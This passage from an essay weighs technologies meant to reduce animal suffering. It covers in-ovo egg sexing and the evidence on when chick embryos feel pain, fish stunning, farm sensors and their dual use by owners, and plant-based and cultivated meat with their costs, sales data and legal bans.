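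That alone does not rule out defence. A baby can't buy an air filter, but the filter in its home still protects it because its parents want to breathe clean air too. Farm animals and people share few such threats, though bird flu and antibiotic-resistant bacteria can both spread from farms to people. Even then, measures that protect people may do nothing for the animals. For example, governments usually respond to bird flu on a poultry farm by killing the whole flock.

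A more serious difference is that the harm is part of an ordinary, legal business. People who fear burglars buy locks to protect themselves, but on a farm the owner causes the harm, buys the technology and decides how to use it. Developers therefore have most reason to build whatever lowers the owner's costs. Sometimes this helps the animals. Sick chickens grow slowly, for example, so the owner benefits from keeping them healthy. But when the owner's interests conflict with the animals', the animals can't buy technology that would protect them.

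Clancy's model of faster science, in which large organisations supply the defence, works badly here for the same reason. In farming, the large organisations include the companies that animals need protection from, while the protectors are mostly charities with small budgets. Faster progress could therefore leave the protectors further behind. A reader of *Why our goal should be to end factory farming* raised a similar objection to the post's optimism: the industry could grow as quickly as the movement against it and use the same technology.

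Decentralisation is also difficult to apply to animals. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that the good guys are in charge, but a hen's safety always depends on whoever is in charge of her. If thousands of independent farmers each decide how to treat their animals, each animal gets whatever protection its farmer chooses to give. Concentrated power can make reform much easier. The campaign against eyestalk ablation reached 150 hatcheries by changing one organisation's rules, and persuading the owners one at a time would have taken much longer.

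Concentrated power can also hurt animals. A government can subsidise factory farms, or make it a crime to film inside one without permission, as several American states have done. Buterin's distrust of central authority is therefore still useful to animal advocates, who need the freedom to investigate and publish. But that freedom is not enough to protect animals, because, like children, they cannot defend their own interests. Societies protect children by giving parents legal duties and letting courts overrule them. The nearest thing farmed animals have to a guardian is their owner, who makes money by selling them.

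### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies for animals

Sandbrink and colleagues' three groups make it easier to see what the proposals have in common. A defensive technology here leaves the farm or road unchanged. To be defensive in Buterin's sense, it must also favour the protectors.

| Technology | Group | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| In-ovo sexing | Safety | Hatcheries |
| Stunning devices for fish | Safety | Fish farms and slaughterhouses |
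| Cameras that monitor welfare | Safety, if the owner acts on the results | Farmers |
| Driverless cars that detect animals | Safety | Carmakers |
| Alternative proteins | Substitute | Food companies and shoppers |
| Contraception in place of culling | Substitute | Land managers |
| Fences and bridges that keep animals off roads | Defensive | Road authorities |
| Vaccine baits for wild animals | Defensive | Governments |

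None of the farm technologies in the table is defensive. In-ovo sexing and stunning devices need the producer's cooperation because they change what the producer does, and alternative proteins need customers. *Stratified Safety* classes alternative proteins mainly as a way to withstand harm, because they make society less dependent on animal products, and partly as prevention, because fewer factory farms would exist in the future. But they don't help a chicken already in a shed withstand its conditions. Differential technology development is a more accurate name than defensive accelerationism for most of these proposals.

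The clearest examples of defensive technology protect wild animals. According to *Stratified Safety*, vehicles kill hundreds of millions of wild animals each year, and the number may rise if driverless cars fail to detect some species. A fence that leads deer to a bridge over the road protects them from cars with or without drivers. It gives drivers no new way to harm deer, though badly placed fences can cut animals off from food and mates.

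Vaccine baits are an even better example. European governments have scattered baits containing rabies vaccine for foxes since 1978, and have eliminated fox rabies from most of western Europe. The foxes only have to eat the bait, and nobody can use the vaccine as a weapon against them. But governments paid for the baits mainly because rabies also threatens people, pets and livestock.

Poaching comes closest to the kind of attack Buterin has in mind, since rangers and poachers are opponents. It also raises his dual-use problem, because a satellite collar that helps rangers find and protect a rhino can also help a poacher who gets hold of the signal. *Stratified Safety* similarly leaves open whether gene editing and tools for communicating with animals would help animals on balance.

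### Cameras, vaccines and contraception

Cameras that investigators use to expose cruelty could count as a defence, since they work without the owner's consent and leave the farm's equipment unchanged. But the owner can also install cameras, and has much better access to the barn. The owner can use them to catch investigators, or to collect years of information about the animals without showing it to anyone. Who benefits from the cameras therefore depends on who has a right to see the recordings. In England, the law has required slaughterhouses to have cameras since 2018 and gives official vets access to the footage, which makes the company's cameras a protection for the animals.

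*Stratified Safety* describes a feedback loop in which a public dashboard of farm data leads to stronger regulation, which leads to better technology and better data. This could work, but the loop has to start with pressure from campaigners or regulators, because companies have little reason to publish evidence against themselves without it.

Controlling disease on farms is harder to judge. A vaccine seems defensive because it attacks the virus and not the animal, but it may also allow the owner to keep more animals in the same space, as antibiotics once did. Suppose 10 percent of the 20,000 hens in a shed fall ill each year, and a vaccine halves that rate, so that 1,000 fall ill instead of 2,000. If the owner then keeps 25,000 hens in the shed, 1,250 fall ill. That is still fewer than before the vaccine, but every hen has a fifth less space. Whether the vaccine has helped the hens depends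 on how bad the disease is compared with the crowding. A legal limit on the number of hens would preserve the vaccine's benefit and prevent the extra crowding.

People have used contraception on wild animals for decades, including wild horses in the American West. Rangers can dart a mare with a vaccine that stops her from conceiving, usually for about a year. This can keep a herd small without rounding up or shooting horses, and can protect the remaining horses from hunger when there is too little grass. Hunger is a harm without an attacker, so contraception resembles medicine, but it works by preventing other horses from being born. Whether that is good for animals depends partly on how those horses' lives would have gone. The horses also have no say in how many of them there should be, and a rancher who wants them gone from public land could use the same darts as someone who wants them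 to have enough to eat.

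## Technologies that change how animals are farmed

Producers have different reasons to adopt in-ovo sexing and precision livestock farming. In-ovo sexing prevents one specific harm and, so far, makes eggs slightly more expensive. Precision livestock farming uses sensors, cameras and machine learning to monitor and manage animals. It generally has to save the farmer money, and the way it does so may harm the animals.

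### Finding the sex of an egg

Hatcheries for egg-laying breeds normally incubate eggs for 21 days, have trained workers sort the chicks by sex, and grind or gas the males, which grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. In-ovo sexing sorts the eggs by sex during incubation instead.

AgFunderNews' *In-ovo sexing hits 40% penetration in the EU* describes two kinds of machine on the market. One kind images the embryo through the shell. The Cheggy machine, from the German company AAT, uses light to detect the colour of the embryo's feathers. It is fast, but it works only on brown-egg breeds, in which male and female chicks have different colours, and about 90 percent of the American market is white eggs. Orbem, another German company, takes an MRI scan of each egg and uses an AI model to detect differences between male and female organs. The company says AI has cut the time per image from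 15 minutes to a split second.

The other machines take a drop of fluid from the sac that collects the embryo's waste. HatchTech's SelEggt system tests the drop for DNA. Only female birds have a W chromosome, so a gene found only on that chromosome identifies a female (Spasowska, Ahsan and Batkowska, 2026, *Excess Cockerels in the Context of Legal Regulations*).

These machines work between day 9 and day 13, and newer ones are meant to work sooner. Omegga, a German start-up, scans eggs with light inside the incubator over several days and finishes by the end of day 6. It has four machines at one German hatchery. The Canadian developers of HyperEye say their machine works by day 4, and they plan to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027.

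### When an embryo might feel pain

The day on which eggs are sexed matters because the hatchery still kills the male embryos. In its draft ban on chick killing, published by the European Commission, the German government considered it settled that embryos feel no pain before day 7 and thought the ability develops between days 7 and 15. From 2024, the law passed in 2021 would therefore have allowed egg sexing only in the first six days of incubation. No machine in commercial use at the time could meet that limit.

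The German agriculture ministry then commissioned research in Munich. *Nociception in Chicken Embryos, Part II* (Kollmansperger et al., 2023) recorded electrical activity in the brains of embryos and found the first normal signals on day 13. *Nociception in Chicken Embryos, Part III* (Süß et al., 2023) found that embryos moved their beaks more after a painful stimulus from day 15, but not earlier. *Nociception in Chicken Embryos, Part I* (Weiss et al., 2023) measured changes in blood pressure and found that a local anaesthetic weakened the response on day 18, which suggests that the embryos were reacting to the stimulus as harmful. Some embryos may have done so on day 15.

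In July 2023 Germany moved the limit to the end of day 12, which let hatcheries keep all the methods they were using. Hörning (2024), in *Kükentötungsverbot*, objects that the research covered a single commercial strain and small samples. He would have preferred a rule requiring hatcheries to stun the embryos first, as Austria does.

In *Development of the capacity to suffer in embryos and chicks*, Mace and Knight (2025) reviewed the wider research and concluded that embryos may be able to suffer by day 18 and probably earlier. But according to one review they included, the embryo is probably in a sleep-like state until it hatches.

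| Machine | Day of sexing | Evidence on pain at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| HyperEye | 4 | Researchers agree that there is none |
| Omegga | 6 | Researchers agree that there is none |
| SelEggt | 9 | Disputed, but before the first recorded brain signals |
| Orbem | 11 to 12 | Disputed, just before the first recorded brain signals |
| Cheggy | 11 to 13 | Disputed, up to the day of the first recorded brain signals |

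Embryos seem unlikely to feel pain on day 9 or day 12 of incubation, though nobody can rule it out. Even the methods used latest in incubation are a large improvement on grinding up hatched chicks. The earliest methods would remove most of the remaining doubt about pain.

### What it costs and who pays

In Hörning's comparison, Cheggy added about €1.20 to the cost of each female chick and the fluid methods about €3. A hen lays roughly 300 eggs a year, so the added cost is between 0.4 and 1 cent per egg. Orbem also puts the increase in shop prices at about a cent per egg. Germans eat an average of 252 eggs a year, according to the *Bericht zur Markt- und Versorgungslage Eier 2026* (2026) from the federal agriculture and food agency (BLE), so in-ovo sexing would cost the average German between €1 and €2.50 a year.

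Even such a small sum can prevent adoption, because somebody in the supply chain has to pay it first. Removing male eggs saves a hatchery some incubator space, but not enough to cover the cost of sexing. AAT's chief executive told AgFunderNews that big American retailers like the idea but "are not willing to pay any extra". Two premium American brands, NestFresh and Vital Farms, are absorbing the cost for now. Producers of ordinary eggs compete mainly on price, so they are less able to do that.

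### What the bans achieved

Innovate Animal Ag's *In-Ovo Sexing* (2026) estimates that about 40 percent of the EU's commercial laying hens came from sexed eggs on 1 June 2026, compared with less than 1 percent in the United States. American producers with a little over 4 percent of the country's hens have announced that they will switch. Innovate Animal Ag, Yaman's think tank, promotes the technology, and over 90 percent of its EU figure is based on manufacturers' reports. Its range for the EU is 36 to 43 percent, so even with a sizeable error the EU would still be far ahead of the United States.

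Germany banned chick killing from January 2022 and France followed a year later. Germany's agriculture ministry had spent several million euros on researching alternatives since 2008, because it thought a ban would only make sense if hatcheries had an alternative to moving abroad (BMEL's *Phasing-out of chick culling*). In 2019 Germany's highest administrative court ruled that economic interest was not a good enough reason to kill the chicks, but let hatcheries continue until egg sexing was available (WATTAgNet's *Culling of male layer chicks can continue in Germany*). Without the research, the ban might have come much later.

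But the research did not end the killing either. Shops had sold eggs from sexed flocks since November 2018, yet hatcheries kept routinely killing male chicks until Germany banned it. Hörning concludes that the sexing machines would have developed more slowly without the ban. The ban also created demand for them outside Germany. Dutch hatcheries already have the machines, largely because they supply German farms, but Orbem says Dutch retailers have resisted paying for the technology in the Netherlands.

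The law left hatcheries free to raise the males instead, and at first most did. The number of male chicks that German hatcheries set aside for rearing fell from 10.6 million in 2022 to 3.1 million in 2025. BLE attributes the renewed growth of German hatcheries to improvements in egg sexing. Producers had sent many of the males to Poland, where activists documented serious abuse, and some of the meat went to Ghana, where it undercut local poultry farmers, according to the German broadcaster DW.

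Critics said Germany's ban had only moved the killing abroad. The number of German hatcheries producing laying hens fell from 22 in 2021 to 8 in 2025, and farmers import many of their young hens. However, Hörning points out that the certification body KAT covers about 86 percent of the places for hens on German farms and forbids chick killing for imported birds too. The large supermarkets made a similar commitment for eggs sold in their shells. The gap is in processed food and restaurants, which used 42 percent of the eggs Germans ate in 2021 and often buy cheap imports. Austria's ban also has a gap, because it exempts chicks used as animal feed, according to Our World in Data (2026).

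Norway and Switzerland have widely adopted egg sexing without a ban on killing male chicks. About 52 percent of Norwegian hens and at least 85 percent of Swiss hens now come from sexed eggs. Each country needs only two machines to supply its whole market. When the main hatcheries switch together, no egg producer can easily undercut the others by buying unsexed chicks, so an industry agreement has much the same effect as a law. Such an agreement would be harder to reach in the United States, where hatcheries are much larger and there is less consensus about who should pay.

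Innovate Animal Ag expects the EU's share to reach about 51 percent by July 2028, mainly because Italy will ban chick killing in January 2027. It says growth may slow after that unless more producers switch voluntarily or the ban becomes EU-wide. Italy's ban may be easy to avoid, because farmers can still buy female chicks from countries that kill the males. The European Commission has promised to propose ending the killing across the EU, but Animal Equality's *Geleakter Gesetzesentwurf* (2026) warns that a leaked draft contains exceptions for imports.

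A British rule about dairy calves had a similar effect. *The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture*, by Constance Li, a co-founder of a non-profit for farmed animals, describes sexed semen, which lets farmers breed mostly female calves and has been on the market since the 1990s. In 2021 the certification scheme that covers 95 percent of British milk stopped farms from routinely killing male calves, and an investor told Li that sales of sexed semen then rose sharply. It now makes up about three quarters of British dairy semen sales.

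The evidence therefore supports using technology and regulation together. Public research gave lawmakers an alternative to chick killing that they could require, and the rules gave producers a reason to buy it and investors a reason to improve it. Orbem alone raised €55.5 million in January 2026, far more than the ministry's "several million". Without a rule, more research money might eventually make egg sexing cheaper than sorting chicks by hand, and Yaman expects the whole industry to switch at that point, but billions of chicks would be killed each year in the meantime.

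### Fish, shrimp and the cost of small animals

In-ovo sexing handles animals one at a time, which is affordable because eggs stay still and machines can move them easily. Live animals, especially small ones, are harder to handle individually. *Individuation is a Key Challenge in Animal Welfare Technology* (Yaman, 2025) explains why, using the example of stunning fish before slaughter.

An electrical stunner shocks fish in bulk as they pass through a tube or along a conveyor belt, so its cost depends mainly on their total volume. It works well on shrimp. With larger fish such as salmon, a strong current can break the spine and spoil the fillet, while a weak one may leave the fish paralysed but conscious. A percussive stunner, which strikes each fish on the head with a bolt, is more reliable for salmon. Salmon and trout producers have adopted it partly because the machine can also bleed the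 fish straight away, which improves the meat.

The cost of percussive stunning rises with the number of fish. A tonne of 8-kilogram salmon is 125 animals, while a tonne of 10-gram shrimp is 100,000. If treating each animal cost one cent, it would add $1.25 to the cost of a tonne of salmon and $1,000 to the cost of a tonne of shrimp. Medium-sized fish such as carp and sea bass fall between the two, and Yaman thinks percussive stunning will need further development before producers can afford it for them. Many fish farms still suffocate fish or chill them in ice while they are conscious.

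### What farm sensors can do

The same economics have shaped precision livestock farming. A dairy cow can produce thousands of dollars' worth of milk a year, so a farmer can justify an ear tag that costs $20 to $40. Tags, collars and capsules in the cow's stomach record temperature, movement and chewing, and software alerts the farmer when a cow seems ill, stressed or ready to breed. A chicken is worth only a few dollars, so poultry farmers rely on cameras, microphones and air sensors that monitor a whole barn. Yaman estimates that tracking individual chickens would have to cost no more than about a cent per bird, which probably means doing it entirely with cameras and software.

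Monitoring a barn can still reveal signs of disease. Frances Colles and colleagues (2016) filmed 31 commercial chicken flocks and found that flocks later infected with Campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, moved differently from the others in their first 7 to 10 days. Ordinary testing would have detected the infection much later. Yaman judges that barn sensors have been moderately successful at detecting disease, heat stress and feeding problems, but worth less to farmers than the equipment for cows.

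Many products have little independent evidence behind them. In a review of sensors for dairy cows, Anna Stygar and colleagues (2021) found 129 products that could help assess welfare, but researchers had tested only 14 percent of them on animals other than those used to develop them. Yaneth Gómez and colleagues (2021) found that the share was 5 percent for pig sensors. Such tests also show only whether a sensor is accurate. An accurate sensor improves welfare only if someone acts on what it detects, for example by treating a lame cow's foot.

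Evidence on productivity is easier to collect because farmers already record output and working hours. Rotary milking parlours with automated equipment have shown 43 percent higher labour efficiency and 14 percent higher milking efficiency than those without. These figures come from different farms, so better management could explain part of the gap.

A system that helps animals can be dual-use, because the owner who controls it can also use it to increase output or cut costs at the animals' expense. A camera that finds lame chickens early enough to treat them might also, like a vaccine, let the owner keep more birds in the barn. A farmer could use software that predicts heat stress to decide when to turn on the fans, or how long to leave them off to save electricity. Sensors that identify the best moment to inseminate a sow can lead to more pregnancies, which put more strain on her body.

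Farmers may have little reason to pay for early detection, even where it would clearly help the animals. Li notes that the American government paid egg and poultry producers more than $1 billion over two years for birds lost to bird flu. Producers sometimes killed the flocks by shutting off the ventilation. Compensation for dead flocks gives producers less reason to buy sensors that might save the birds.

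### The argument for restricting them

Some animal advocates want to restrict or ban precision livestock farming on factory farms. They argue that farmers will buy a system mainly when it lowers the cost of producing an animal. Competition would then pass some of the saving on to shoppers, who would buy more meat, and farms would raise more animals. Total suffering could grow even if each animal were slightly better off. Large farms can also afford the equipment more easily than small ones, so it may help them gain market share.

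These advocates prefer to act before most farms have the equipment. Farmers who have already bought it would lose money under a ban, so they would fight it harder. The advocates also hope for support from small farmers, who fear competition from larger, more automated rivals.

The main reply is that people cannot look after animals individually on today's farms without machines. Yaman writes that one farmer can keep track of a few hundred or even thousands of animals, but not of 50,000 chickens or five million tilapia. Banning sensors would leave those animals in the same barns and tanks with less attention. A second reply is that the extra animals may be too few to outweigh a real improvement in each one's life, which a simple calculation can test.

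### How much better would each animal's life have to be?

Suppose a technology cuts the cost of producing an animal by a share c, and the price falls by the same share. Let e be the price elasticity of demand, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by e percent. The number of animals then rises by about ec. If suffering per animal falls by a share r, the new total is (1 + ec)(1 − r) times the old one. Total suffering falls only if

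r > ec / (1 + ec)

In *The Impact of Food Prices on Consumption* (2010), Tatiana Andreyeva, Michael Long and Kelly Brownell averaged the results of 160 studies of American demand for food. With their elasticities and a 10 percent fall in cost, the break-even points are:

| Product | Elasticity (e) | Rise in the number of animals | Fall in suffering per animal needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
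| Eggs | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Milk | 0.59 | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Chicken and other poultry | 0.68 | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Pork | 0.72 | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Beef | 0.75 | 7.5% | 7.0% |

German data also suggest that people buy almost as many eggs when the price rises. Between 2020 and 2022, the price of barn eggs rose by 43 percent and egg consumption per person fell by 5 percent, according to figures Hörning collected. This would imply an elasticity of about 0.12, but other things also changed in those years, including the price of nearly all other food.

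The 10 percent fall in cost is an assumption. Feed makes up 60 to 70 percent of the cost of raising a pig in many operations, so a system that saved a tenth of the feed would cut costs by 6 to 7 percent, before counting the cost of the system itself. If costs fell by 6.5 percent, the break-even point for pork would be about 4.5 percent. A much more powerful technology that cut costs by 30 percent would raise it to nearly 18 percent.

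Several of the assumptions make the rise in numbers look too large. Shops and slaughterhouses add their own costs, so a 10 percent saving on the farm reduces the shop price by less than 10 percent. Producers may also keep part of the saving. Other assumptions make the rise look too small. People in poorer countries often respond more strongly to prices than Americans do, and producers could export the cheaper meat to them. If chicken became cheaper and people ate it instead of beef, the number of animals would rise much faster than the amount of meat, because it takes well over a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. The calculation also assumes that the extra animals' lives are bad enough to count as a loss, and that people can measure suffering well enough to say it has fallen by 6 percent.

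Within these limits, the calculation weakens the case for a complete ban. A modest cost saving leads to a modest rise in the number of animals, and a system that reliably prevented a common painful condition could reduce suffering by more than the extra animals add. But the calculation does not justify a system that makes each animal's life worse. If costs fell by 10 percent and the owner used the sensors to crowd pigs so that each suffered 5 percent more, total suffering would rise by about 13 percent. Whether a system helps or harms each animal therefore matters more than the exact elasticity, and the evidence is weakest on that question.

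In-ovo sexing easily passes the same test because it raises costs. A German barn egg cost 19.4 cents in 2022, so adding 0.4 to 1 cent would raise the price by 2 to 5 percent. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.27, people would buy about 0.6 to 1.4 percent fewer eggs, and farms would reduce their hen numbers proportionally.

### Rules for the use of sensors

A narrower alternative to a ban is to regulate how farms use the equipment. In an essay for *Aeon*, the philosophers Virginie Simoneau-Gilbert and Jonathan Birch propose that farms should not use it to keep animals at higher densities, and should have to disclose and respond to the welfare problems it detects. Li adds that sensors could improve welfare labels. Today's labels mostly certify conditions, such as access to the outdoors, because checking how the animals are doing takes too much labour. With sensor data, a certifier could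 check whether hens actually go outside and how many are lame.

Some companies already share such information. The Dutch pork producer Vion gave slaughterhouse footage to the AI4Animals project, whose software looks for pigs that lag behind, perhaps because of an injury, and for signs that a pig is still conscious after stunning. Walmart requires its fresh pork suppliers to have video monitoring on sow farms and to accept unannounced video audits.

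Most owners would need more pressure. Farmers in a Midwestern poll ranked data privacy as their second-biggest concern about the technology, after cost, and start-ups now design their systems so that nobody can see the recordings without the farmer's permission. Rules about crowding and disclosure would therefore have to give inspectors a right of access. If governments will not grant that right, restricting the equipment becomes more attractive, because outsiders can more easily find out whether a farm has a sensor system than how the owner uses it.

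### Do better farms make animal farming more secure?

People who want to end animal farming object more generally that every reform may make the industry more acceptable and easier to defend. NestFresh sells eggs from sexed flocks as "Humanely Hatched" and says the label strengthens its reputation as an ethical brand. A shopper who was uneasy about eggs might buy them again, although the hens live much as they did before. Hörning, who considers the German ban a success, accepts that egg sexing leaves the intensive system unchanged. Germans ate four more eggs each in 2025 than in 2024, although nothing suggests that the ban was the reason.

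Yaman replies that most of the growth in demand is for chicken and fish, which people farm in enormous numbers, and that small traditional farms cannot meet this demand. If it persists for decades, refusing to improve large farms would mean accepting a great deal of avoidable suffering in the hope of ending animal farming sooner. To justify that, advocates would need good evidence that bad conditions hasten the end of farming. There is little such evidence in the history of factory farming, since the industry has grown for decades while its conditions were bad.

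The objection is more convincing for equipment that lowers costs and takes years to pay for itself. An owner who has borrowed money to fit a barn with cameras and automatic feeders has a strong reason to keep it full and to oppose laws that would empty it. Egg sexing gives owners less reason to oppose such laws because it still costs more than it saves. The campaign against chick killing also led a German court to reject profit as a sufficient reason for killing the chicks, and campaigners could try to use that argument against other farming practices.

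## Technologies that replace farmed animals

Alternative proteins are foods meant to replace animal products, made from plants, through fermentation or from cultured animal cells. Because they compete with animal farms instead of improving them, they avoid the objection that they make farming more respectable. Their supporters' boldest claim is that once these foods match animal products on price, taste and convenience, most people will switch, and farming will shrink without anyone having to change their mind about animals.

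Jacob Peacock's *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) tests this claim against the available studies and concludes that it is probably false. A revised version appeared in the journal *Appetite* in January 2026, and Peacock says its overall conclusion is the same. Some supporters reply that hardly anyone believes the claim in this form. They think most people won't consider substitutes until they match meat on price, taste and convenience, but that habit, marketing and public policy will still affect what people buy. This view is more plausible, but accepting it means giving up the hope that technology alone can replace farmed animals.

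### A test in a university restaurant

Peacock considers an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) probably the best evidence of what people do when price and convenience are equal. In autumn 2019, one campus restaurant added Impossible ground beef, a plant-based imitation, to its tacos, burritos and salads. Students paid for meals by the term, so it cost them nothing extra, and the same staff served it at the same counter as the meat. *Increasing the Selection of Low-Carbon-Footprint Entrées* (Malan, Bartolotto and colleagues, 2022) compared ten weeks of sales with the same weeks a year earlier and with sales at two other campus restaurants, using data on 645,822 main dishes. The detailed results are in the dissertation *Swap the Meat, Save the Planet* (Malan, 2020).

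| Share of main dishes sold at the restaurant | Autumn 2018 | Autumn 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All meat and fish | 83.1% | 75.8% |
| Beef | 35.8% | 32.5% |
| Poultry | 35.9% | 31.9% |
| Impossible | 0% | 11.4% |
| Other vegetarian dishes | 16.9% | 12.8% |

Of every 100 Impossible dishes sold, about 64 seem to have replaced meat or fish and 36 beans, vegetables or cheese. At the restaurant next door, where the menu stayed the same, the share of meat and fish rose from 80.9 to 83.1 percent. At the third restaurant it fell only slightly, from 78.6 to 77.5 percent. The new dish therefore probably reduced the share of meat, but three quarters of the dishes sold still contained meat.

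The fall in poultry's share is encouraging for animal welfare because giving up chicken spares far more animals than giving up beef. Although Impossible imitates beef, poultry lost a slightly larger proportion of its share than beef did, while poultry's share rose at both of the other restaurants.

Meat and fish made up a smaller share of the restaurant's sales, but it sold 13 percent more main dishes than the year before, so the number of meat and fish dishes rose from about 103,700 to 107,100. Some students may have come over from the other two restaurants, which both sold less. Across all three, the share of meat and fish fell from 81.2 to 78.6 percent. The combined figure is a fairer measure of what students ate, although one of the other restaurants also changed its menu.

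The restaurant ran a climate campaign alongside the new dishes, so the study cannot separate the effect of the food from that of the campaign. Malan also ran an online experiment in which 437 students and staff chose between chicken enchiladas and plant-based tacos. About 39 percent chose the tacos when the menu had no message, 40 percent when it mentioned the environment and 36 percent when it mentioned health. These differences could easily be due to chance. A line on a menu is much weaker than a ten-week campaign, but the result gives little reason to think that the campaign caused most of the change at the restaurant.

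The test was also not entirely fair to substitutes. Students who wanted chicken or steak had no close imitation to choose, and ten weeks is a short time to change a habit. Students paid the same for the Impossible dishes as for meat dishes, but the Impossible dishes cost UCLA more, and it found them too expensive to extend to its other restaurants.

### Taste and price outside the university

Some plant-based products now come close to meat in blind tests. *Open-Source Benchmarking of Plant-Based and Animal Meats* (Van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto, 2026) analyses tastings by 2,684 non-vegetarians in San Francisco and New York. Each person tried five plant-based products and one animal product of the same type without knowing which was which, and rated them from 1 to 7. The best plant-based product scored 0.1 points below meat for unbreaded chicken fillets, 0.2 for nuggets and 0.3 for burgers.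 The gap was 1.5 points for steak and 2.0 for bacon. For the chicken fillet, 40 percent of tasters preferred the animal version, 32 percent preferred the plant-based one, and the rest rated them equally.

However, shoppers often get a plant-based product that is worse than the best one. Across all 14 types of food, meat averaged 5.7, the best plant-based product 5.0 and the average plant-based product 4.3. In another test, 116 diners at a university rated animal-based meatballs as clearly tastier than plant-based ones (St. Pierre, Koosis and colleagues, 2026, *The meatball matchup*).

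Van den Bedem and colleagues also found that plant-based products had 5 to 14 percent of sales in the categories where they tasted most like meat, and less than 1 percent where they did not. Better taste probably explains part of this pattern, but companies may also have put more effort into burgers and nuggets because they expected them to sell. Even in nuggets, where the best product nearly matches chicken, the plant-based share was only about 6 percent. Price could be the reason, since plant-based meat and seafood often cost two to four times as much as the conventional product, according to *Growth and challenges in the sector* by the Good Food Institute (GFI), a non-profit that promotes alternative proteins.

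*Substitution patterns and price response for plant-based meat alternatives* (Jahn, Guhl and Erhard, 2024) tested how far price cuts would move people from beef to plant-based burgers. In the experiment, 1,123 Americans chose among a beef burger, a plant-based burger that imitates beef, a veggie burger and a falafel burger. Each burger normally cost $10, but some participants saw one priced at $7.50 or $12.50. About 73 percent chose beef. A 10 percent cut in the price of the imitation burger raised the number of people choosing it by about 14 percent, but reduced the number choosing beef by only 1.3 percent.

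These orders were hypothetical, and people may behave differently with their own money. Peacock reports that studies of actual purchases have inconsistent results, and that some estimates suggest people buy more of an animal product when its plant-based equivalent gets cheaper.

Jahn and colleagues also simulated a menu without beef, based on an earlier survey of 1,003 people. About 69 percent would then choose one of the plant-based burgers and 31 percent would choose nothing. So most people find the substitutes acceptable but prefer meat when it is available. On these numbers, a rule about what a canteen serves would change far more meals than a discount would.

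The Consumer Daily's *US Plant-Based Sales Fall Again as Taste, Price Lag* (2026) reports that American sales of plant-based foods fell for a second year in a row in 2025, by 2 percent to $7.9 billion, while global sales rose by 3 percent to $28.9 billion. According to Mishra (2026), sales grew in Germany, Italy, France and Spain but fell in Britain and the Netherlands. Astley, in *Europe's plant-based food retail market grows as prices become more competitive*, links growth in volume to a narrowing price gap, which supports the idea that price affects sales.

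But sales of substitutes can grow without meat sales falling. Independent Ag Network's *U.S. Meat Sales Reach Record High as Consumers Prioritize Protein* (2026) puts American retail meat sales at a record $112 billion in 2025. Spending rose by 6.8 percent, and the weight sold rose by 2 percent even though shoppers paid nearly 5 percent more per pound.

New foods have often added to what people eat rather than replacing older foods. *On the Intertwining of Cellular Agriculture and Animal Agriculture* (2022) cites Richard York's findings that the rise of chicken only slightly displaced beef and pork, and that fish farming did not reduce the catch of wild fish. Food habits may still shift over a generation as younger people grow up with different products, and a few years of sales data cannot rule that out. Plant-based milk had reached about 15 percent of American milk sales by 2018, which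 shows that a substitute can become common, but this took decades and did not end dairy farming.

### What keeps cultivated meat expensive

Cultivated meat could imitate meat more closely than plant-based products can, because it consists of animal cells. A producer takes cells from an animal, puts them in a warm tank called a bioreactor, and feeds them growth medium, a liquid containing sugar, amino acids, salts and proteins that stimulate the cells to divide. To form a steak rather than mince, the cells also need an edible scaffold to grow on.

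Estimates of the cost of cultivated meat come mainly from engineering models, since nobody has run a factory on the scale of an ordinary meat plant. David Humbird (2021) estimated $37 per kilogram for one common design and $51 for another. Patrick Negulescu and colleagues (2023) estimated $35 with conventional stirred tanks and $17 with 262,000-litre tanks that mix the liquid with rising air bubbles. Those tanks would be about ten times as large as those drug companies normally use for animal cells. The estimate is about $23 to $26 for a continuous process that Laura Pasitka and colleagues (2024) tested on chicken cells. These figures exclude distribution and shops' margins, and wholesale chicken usually costs only a few dollars per kilogram.

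Three problems account for much of the cost:

- *Cell density.* Growing cells release ammonia and lactate, which slow their growth, and they need oxygen, but vigorous stirring can tear them apart. A thin soup of cells needs more tanks for each kilogram of meat.
- *Growth medium.* Drug companies can afford very pure ingredients because a gram of their product may be worth thousands of dollars. Food producers need to replace them with cheap ones, such as broken-down plant protein, that still keep the cells growing.
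- *Sterility.* Animal cells divide about once a day and have no immune system in the tank. A bacterium that divided every half hour could in theory have over 200 trillion descendants in that time, so one leak can ruin a batch. Clean rooms and sterile equipment are expensive, and larger tanks put more meat at risk.

The cost of the medium needed for a kilogram of meat depends on cell density. If the medium costs $1 per litre, a kilogram of meat requires $20 of medium when each litre yields 50 grams of cells, but only $5 when each litre yields 200 grams. Pasitka and colleagues improved both density and medium, reaching 130 million cells per millilitre, far more than older processes, with an animal-free medium that cost $0.63 per litre. Humbird had concluded that cultivated meat would need cheaper medium and more efficient cells to displace ordinary meat, but that these would not be enough.

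Companies have lowered costs by mixing a small amount of cultivated meat with plant ingredients. If the cells cost $25 per kilogram and the plant ingredients $5, a half-and-half product costs $15 per kilogram and one with 3 percent cells costs $5.60. Good Meat has sold a 3 percent product in Singapore. A product with so little cultivated meat is affordable, but it is mainly a plant-based food, and the cells have to improve the flavour enough to justify including them.

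### Approvals and bans

In December 2020, Singapore became the first country to approve cultivated meat. The United States followed in June 2023, when it allowed Good Meat and Upside Foods to sell cultivated chicken. Two expensive restaurants served it briefly, according to Fortune (2024). Regulators in Israel and Australia have since approved products, but the quantities on sale remain tiny.

Governments began banning cultivated meat before most people could try it. Italy banned it in 2023, and Florida became the first American state to do so in May 2024. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said he was protecting people from a plan of the "global elite" (Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy*). Alabama, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Indiana and Texas followed. South Dakota's ban took effect in July 2026 (Oklahoma Farm Report's *Alternative Proteins*, 2026).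 More than a fifth of Americans live in these eight states.

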